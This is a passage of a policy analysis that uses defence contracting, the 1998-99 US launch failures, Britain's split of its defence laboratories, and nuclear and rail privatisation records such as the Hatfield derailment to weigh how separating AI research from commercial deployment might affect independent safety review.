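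The Army's program, Future Combat Systems, was meant to connect new vehicles, drones and sensors through one network, at an estimated cost of about $160 billion. Boeing led the work with SAIC. The Army at first wanted Boeing to concentrate on development, so that hopes of production work would not influence its advice. By 2007 the Army planned to give Boeing early production contracts too.

GAO saw benefits in the Army and Boeing working closely together, because problems came up early and both sides could respond. But it warned in 2007 that the Army could become too committed to joint decisions to judge them independently. The Defense Department cancelled the program in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. Immature technology and changing wars caused much of the failure, so the integrator's conflict of interest explains only part of it. Goodfire similarly risks losing its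 independent judgment by helping OpenAI fix problems in training.

Congress responded by restricting integrators throughout the Defense Department. An integrator may not now have a direct financial interest in building any part of the system it manages, unless the Secretary of Defense certifies to Congress that the company won the building work in a fair competition, or if a subcontractor chose the company through a process it did not control. Since October 2010 the department has also been barred from giving new integrator contracts on a major system to any company that was not already doing that work on the system in January 2008.

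Both programs are better evidence about waste and poor performance than about safety, but they show what happens to technical objections when the seller makes the decisions and the buyer's engineers can only comment. Microsoft treated OpenAI's warning about Bing Chat similarly.

### Six failed launches

Space launches provide a rare count of failures before and after a change in independent review. Six American launches failed between August 1998 and May 1999.

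| Date | Rocket | Customer | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 1998 | Titan IV | Government | Damaged wiring caused a short circuit |
| August 26, 1998 | Delta III | Commercial | The steering system used up its hydraulic fluid |
| April 9, 1999 | Titan IV | Government | Tape on a connector kept two upper stages from separating |
| April 27, 1999 | Athena II | Commercial | The cover over the satellite did not come off |
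| April 30, 1999 | Titan IV | Government | A misplaced decimal point in the guidance data |
| May 4, 1999 | Delta III | Commercial | An engine's combustion chamber burst |

The three Titan failures cost the government about $3 billion in rockets and satellites, more than four years of combined funding for Aerospace and MITRE at the 1995 rate.

The Air Force had been cutting the number of people who checked its launches. After the Cold War, it reduced its own engineering staff and relied more on contractors to check their own work. GAO found that funding for the defence research centers rose by about 23 percent between fiscal 1985 and 1990 and then fell. Aerospace had fewer engineers to review Air Force rockets.

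Larry Welch, a retired Air Force general, led the official inquiry, which reported in November 1999. It blamed poor engineering and workmanship by the contractors, unclear responsibility within the government, and a greater emphasis on saving money than on successful launches. It recommended more government oversight and a stronger independent technical review, including by Aerospace. The Air Force largely followed this advice. Aerospace's engineers again checked designs, manufacturing records and test data for each rocket and told the Air Force whether they judged it ready. An Air Force commander still made the final decision.

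The record improved. Titan IV had failed in 4 of its first 27 launches, and its remaining 12 all succeeded. That run alone is weak evidence, since a rocket still failing at the old rate would have had about a 15 percent chance of 12 straight successes. Atlas V and Delta IV, which replaced Titan, provide a longer record. By 2019 the Air Force counted more than 70 national security launches in a row without a failure. If each launch had carried a 5 percent risk of failure, the chance of 70 straight successes would have been about 3 percent.

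Launches therefore almost certainly became safer, but it is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from independent review, because other changes happened too. Atlas V and Delta IV were new designs. Their makers had tightened their own quality checks, and in 2006 they combined their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The government began paying many of the launch companies' fixed costs, which made it easier to keep experienced staff and delay a doubtful launch. Managers who had just lost $3 billion of equipment were also more cautious. After six failures in nine months, some improvement was likely even if nobody changed anything.

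The commercial failures are not a clean comparison either. Delta III and Athena II flew without the Air Force's full review and failed three times between them, but both were new rockets, which fail more often than established ones.

The April 30 failure shows that the details of a check matter. An engineer had entered −0.1992476 for a guidance value that should have been −1.992476. A separate contractor tested the flight software with a standard value instead of the one the rocket would fly with. Engineers at the launch site noticed odd readings a week before the launch and asked about them, but nobody traced the cause. An AI evaluator could make the same mistake by testing a model with different settings or filters from those customers will use.

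### Britain divides its defence laboratories

Britain tried a full structural separation. Its Defence Evaluation and Research Agency did research for the Ministry of Defence, advised it on purchases and tested weapons. In July 2001 the government divided the agency in two. About a quarter of the staff stayed in the ministry as the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The rest went to a new company, QinetiQ, which the government intended to sell.

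The government had first considered privatizing nearly everything. The United States objected that it could not share secrets as freely with a private company, so Dstl kept the most sensitive work, such as defence against chemical and biological weapons. Dstl also gave the ministry advice that no seller could influence. QinetiQ could sell its technology to others but continued to advise the ministry, so the government required barriers between the company's advisers and its sales staff, and kept a special share that let it enforce them.

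In 2003 the American investment firm Carlyle bought about a third of QinetiQ for £42 million, and in 2006 QinetiQ's shares began trading on the stock market. Britain's National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, found in 2007 that the privatization had met its main aims and made money for taxpayers, but that the ministry could have got tens of millions of pounds more. The ministry had chosen Carlyle as its preferred buyer before settling important matters, including a 25-year contract for QinetiQ to run the ministry's test sites, and Carlyle had more bargaining power once the other bidders had gone.

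The auditors were especially critical of the managers' rewards. QinetiQ's ten most senior managers had invested about £540,000, and their shares were worth £107 million when the company joined the stock market, roughly 200 times as much. The ministry had let them negotiate their share scheme with the bidders during the sale, so the people who knew most about the laboratory's value had a personal interest in the terms. If a government ordered an AI company to spin off its laboratory, it would need its own experts to value the model weights and contracts, and it should settle the licence before choosing a buyer.

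The auditors studied value for money, not safety, but a later inquiry examined one case of QinetiQ's work as a safety adviser. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reported in 2009 on how the ministry and its contractors had assessed the aircraft's dangers. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left about 40 percent of the hazards it identified "open" and another 30 percent "unclassified". The ministry had hired QinetiQ as an independent adviser on this assessment. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ approved it without properly reading the reports and was too eager to please its customer.

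QinetiQ had not built the Nimrod and did not gain from keeping it flying, so it met the usual test of independence. It still failed, because it wanted the ministry's goodwill and did not do the work. Nobody can know whether the undivided agency would have done better. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator with the power to set and enforce safety rules, instead of relying only on better advisers.

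### A single buyer

Defence differs from AI mainly in that one customer, the US government, pays both the company that builds a rocket and the center that checks it. The government can refuse to buy from a manufacturer that will not open its records. Under Department of Defense rules, companies that support the government in this work may have to sign confidentiality agreements directly with the manufacturers whose data they read. In AI, METR and Apollo have to negotiate access with each developer, and no customer is large enough to insist on it for them.

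A government could do the same for AI by buying only models that an independent center had examined from the inside. But the leading developers get most of their revenue from private customers, so they could refuse the government's terms and keep selling to everyone else. A research laboratory with no products would have even less to lose by refusing, unless the government funded it or supplied its chips. The center would need a law or a condition of funding to get access to such a laboratory.

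The government also bears most of the loss when a military rocket fails, so it has a direct reason to pay for checks, whereas an AI accident may mostly harm people who never bought the model. A failed launch is obvious within hours, so the Air Force could count its failures and see that its cuts had gone too far. If independent review of AI models became weaker, the first failures might go unnoticed.

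## Did accidents rise when nuclear power and railways were split up?

Nuclear power and railways, unlike AI, have long accident records that can be compared before and after a reorganization. In the 1990s, many American states and the British government began breaking up integrated companies in these industries, and critics feared that owners under commercial pressure would neglect safety. Researchers later found no general rise in accidents in the records. But a British derailment in 2000 showed how a known danger can go unfixed when two companies share responsibility for it.

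### American reactors change hands

Most American nuclear reactors used to belong to utilities whose prices state regulators set to cover their costs plus a profit. As states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities transferred about half of the country's roughly 100 reactors to independent power producers, which sold electricity at market prices. Some of these producers were affiliates of the utility's own parent company, so not every transfer was a full separation.

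Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that were sold with those that stayed under price regulation. Her method, difference-in-differences, separates the effect of a sale from improvements that were happening everywhere. Suppose the sold reactors went from 10 unsafe events a year to 6 after the sales, while the others went from 9 to 7. The sold reactors improved by 2 more than the others, so the estimated effect of the sales is 2 fewer events a year. The estimate relies on the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales. Hausman also adjusted for differences in the plants' size and technology.

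In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reports that four measures fell at the reactors that changed hands: unplanned power changes that pointed to a malfunction, fires, serious enforcement actions by the safety regulator, and workers' radiation exposure. She calls the estimates "noisy" because unsafe events are rare. The size of the improvement is therefore uncertain, but its direction held up under several versions of the analysis. Enforcement actions also depend partly on how strict the inspectors are.

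The sold reactors' output also rose by 10 percentage points, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to research by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram that Hausman cites. Running the reactors more could have led to more accidents, but apparently it didn't.

Hausman thinks the new owners improved management and maintenance, which helped both output and safety, because an unsafe reactor loses money when it has to shut down. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $20 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, a day's closure loses its owner $480,000 and a month's closure $14.4 million, not counting repairs. A regulated utility had less to lose because it could often recover its costs from customers. Some of the new owners, such as Entergy, also ran several reactors and could share experience between them, so the change in prices may not explain all of the improvement.

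An AI developer has nearly the opposite incentive, because it loses revenue when it delays a model for more testing. A regulator that could quickly suspend a faulty model would give the developer more reason to be careful, as the threat of closure does for a reactor's owner. Hausman stresses that her explanation depends on a strong regulator that can shut plants down. She adds that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs. An AI laboratory running out of money could be similarly tempted to skip safety work.

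No reactor in either group had a catastrophic accident, so Hausman could not measure that risk directly. She assumed that plants with fewer small failures were also less likely to have a large one.

### Britain separates track from trains

State-owned British Rail ran nearly all of Britain's main-line trains and owned the track. From April 1994 the government divided it into about 100 organizations and sold most of them. A new company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals and joined the stock market in 1996. Train companies competed for contracts to run services, using trains leased from other companies. Railtrack hired engineering contractors to maintain the track.

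Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, examined accidents from 1967 to 2003. British Rail had been getting safer for decades. Fatal train collisions and derailments per train-kilometre, for example, fell by about 5 percent a year. Evans extended these trends past 1994 and compared them with what happened. The table gives his results for the nine or ten years after privatisation, from the OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010), which he also wrote.

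| Type of accident | Expected from British Rail's trend | Actual | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatal train collisions, derailments and overruns | 10.8 | 9 | −1.8 (5.0) |
| Other fatal accidents to people, excluding trespassers | 319 | 209 | −110 (26) |
| Fatal collisions between trains and road vehicles | 43.5 | 28 | −15.5 (11.4) |
| Significant train accidents, mostly not fatal | 1,146 | 915 | −231 (55) |

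Every type of accident was less common than the old trend predicted. The standard error measures how uncertain each difference is. A difference of less than about twice its standard error could easily be chance, so only the second and fourth rows show a clear improvement. Fatal train accidents were so rare that even eight more than expected over the decade would have been within the margin of error. Evans concludes that there is no evidence that privatisation made the railway less safe, but he does not claim that it made the railway safer.

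Train accidents killed 59 people, compared with about 40 expected. The difference comes from a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London in 1999, which killed 31 people after a driver passed a red signal. Evans sees no specific link to privatisation, because British Rail would have used the same types of train. But that does not show whether British Rail would have dealt better with the signal, which drivers had passed at red eight times in the previous six years.

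The writer Christian Wolmar argued that neither Ladbroke Grove nor the derailment at Hatfield a year later would have happened under British Rail. Evans finds this plausible but impossible to prove. He points out that people can study the accidents that happened, but not the ones British Rail would have had and the new companies avoided. His comparison with the old trend is meant to allow for both kinds of accident.

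The trend is only an estimate of what British Rail would have achieved, and other things changed after 1994. The government's Railway Inspectorate grew from about 70 staff at privatisation to 200 in 2006. A new system that automatically brakes trains near red signals also came into use. Fatal accidents caused by missed signals had averaged about four a decade, and by 2010 there had been none since Ladbroke Grove. So some of the good record came from regulation and equipment that an undivided railway could also have had.

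Japan privatised its national railway in 1987, but mostly split it by region and kept track and trains together. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) counts 331 train accidents there over the next twenty years, compared with 452 expected from the earlier trend, though the difference could be due to chance. Accidents stayed below the earlier trend in both Japan and Britain, although only Britain had separated track from trains.

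### The new rail beside the old one

On October 17, 2000, an express train from London was travelling at 115 miles per hour when a rail shattered beneath it near Hatfield. One 35-metre length of rail broke into over 300 pieces. Four people died and more than 70 were injured.

Railtrack knew that the rail was in bad condition. Repeated wheel pressure can cause fine cracks near a rail's inner edge, and by late 1999 Railtrack's engineers were worried about such cracks along the whole line. According to the North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023), a review in early 2000 listed the curve where the train later derailed among the most urgent sites. Engineers moved its repair from May to April, and new rail arrived on April 28. Then work at a neighbouring site overran, and the new rail lay beside the cracked one for almost six months. A prosecutor later told a court that the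 fault had been identified 21 months before the crash.

The contractor, Balfour Beatty, inspected the track every week. Its staff had only four seconds' view of an approaching express, so they often looked at the rails from the side of the line. The last visual inspection was in the week before the derailment, BreakingNews.ie reported.

The official investigation found that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage inspection and maintenance effectively, and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty. Kemp's *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash* describes how much engineering knowledge Railtrack had passed to contractors. Railtrack's regional quality manager, whose job required excellent knowledge of railway engineering, told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety."

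Either company could have pressed harder for the repair, and a speed limit would have reduced the danger in the meantime. But Railtrack was reluctant to impose speed limits because its most important target was reducing delays, and it had to compensate train companies for those it caused. After the crash, Railtrack's chief executive told members of Parliament that performance and safety were in conflict. The head of the train company blamed "complete incompetence by the management somewhere between Railtrack and the contractor", according to the Evatt Foundation.

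Kemp thinks the official investigation concentrated too much on maintenance. Whether a rail cracks also depends on the steel, the weight and suspension of the trains, the shape of their wheels and how well the curve is greased. British Rail's departments could all consult one technical centre, which had studied this kind of cracking in the 1970s, and British Rail's chairman was ultimately accountable for safety. After the split, no single person or organization had that responsibility, and it was unclear whether the track owner or the train companies should make sure that curves were properly greased. Too little grease wears out the wheels, and too much makes trains take longer to stop. After the crash, investigators found that many of the greasing devices did not work.

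Kemp was engineering director of the company that designed the express's locomotive, so he has some interest in an explanation that spreads the blame. He also concedes that British Rail had never asked train designers to guard against this kind of cracking, so the split worsened an existing weakness rather than creating the whole problem.

In 2005 a court fined Balfour Beatty £10 million, later reduced to £7.5 million, and fined Railtrack's successor £3.5 million, according to the trade magazine Building. The judge dismissed the manslaughter charges against individual managers.

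### How a good average can hide a new danger

Evans's method can show whether accidents rose after the whole package of changes to Britain's railways, but it can't separate the effects of each change. Suppose an undivided railway would have had 11 fatal train accidents in a decade. Splitting it causes two more because companies fail to coordinate, while better brakes and more inspectors prevent four. The total falls to nine, the number Britain actually had, even though the split made the railway more dangerous.

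Hatfield was one of those nine accidents. Another, also on track maintained by a contractor, was the derailment at Potters Bar in May 2002, which killed seven people. The Health and Safety Executive, which then regulated railway safety, blamed the poor condition of a set of points, the moving rails that guide trains from one track to another. It also criticized the response to a report of a rough ride in the area the night before the derailment, according to The Independent. The contractor, Jarvis, had suggested sabotage, but the regulator found no evidence of it.

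Other measures revealed problems earlier than fatal accidents did. Two months before Hatfield, the rail regulator Tom Winsor was alarmed at the rise in broken rails and reported that Railtrack tolerated "large numbers of defects", according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record*. Most broken rails harm nobody, so a count of accidents would have missed them.

Counts of smaller incidents can also mislead, because a company may report more incidents when it takes safety more seriously, as Rune Elvik warned in a review cited by the OECD report. If AI companies reported more incidents after a split, their models might be no more dangerous than before.

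### Putting the railway back together

The arrangements for checking safety did not last long either. At first Railtrack approved the safety plans of the train companies that paid to use its track, and set their safety standards. By the late 1990s this role seemed inappropriate for a commercial company. The Railway Inspectorate took over approving the plans in 2000, and an industry-wide body later took over the standards. Since privatisation, the inspectorate had also published fewer accident reports, while the industry held more of its own inquiries and generally kept the results private. In 2005 the government created an independent accident investigator, which soon examined about 45 accidents and near misses a year.

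Hatfield also ruined Railtrack financially. The company imposed speed limits across the country while it searched for similar cracks, and it went into administration, a form of bankruptcy, in October 2001. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, took over the track the following year and brought routine maintenance in-house to better control quality and costs. It also replaced and ground rails more intensively than either of its predecessors. Kemp notes that this required a 200 percent increase in subsidy, so the better track depended on money as well as reorganization.

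Even then the government was not satisfied with the railway's performance and announced another review in January 2004, according to the National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004). In 2014 official statisticians classified Network Rail as part of the public sector. Since 2025 the government has been taking over train companies as their contracts end and bringing track and trains together under a new body, Great British Railways. Ministers have mostly justified these changes by promising better punctuality, lower costs and clearer accountability to passengers, rather than fewer accidents. According to a column in Passenger Transport, the new body will help correct the fragmentation that contributed to Hatfield.

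Bringing maintenance in-house did not end this kind of accident. In February 2007, a train derailed at Grayrigg in north-west England, killing one passenger. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Report 20/2008* (2008) identifies the immediate cause as deterioration of a set of points. By then Network Rail both owned and maintained the track, and its inspections had missed the problem, according to Railnews (2007). Inspections can be neglected just as badly when one company is in charge of both, although it is easier to tell afterward who was responsible.

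### Regulators and familiar hazards

The records of nuclear power and railways show that a dangerous industry can be split up without raising its accident rate. But both industries had regulators that could force a company to stop operating, and decades of experience with how reactors and rails fail. Frontier AI has weaker regulators, and its developers are still learning how their models fail.

Neither case separated research from commercial deployment. The reactors were already built when they changed hands, and Britain divided a working railway. The new reactor owners gained by keeping a proven machine running safely, whereas an AI company has to decide whether a new, partly understood model is ready for use. The railway evidence is more relevant to what happens after release, when a laboratory and a product company would share responsibility for monitoring and repairs.

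Evans could judge the break-up of Britain's railways only because he had 27 years of consistent records from before it, and even those contained just 71 fatal train accidents. Australia and Canada also reorganized their railways, but they changed their definitions too often to allow the same comparison. A government that planned to split AI companies would need to decide what to count and start counting it well before the split.
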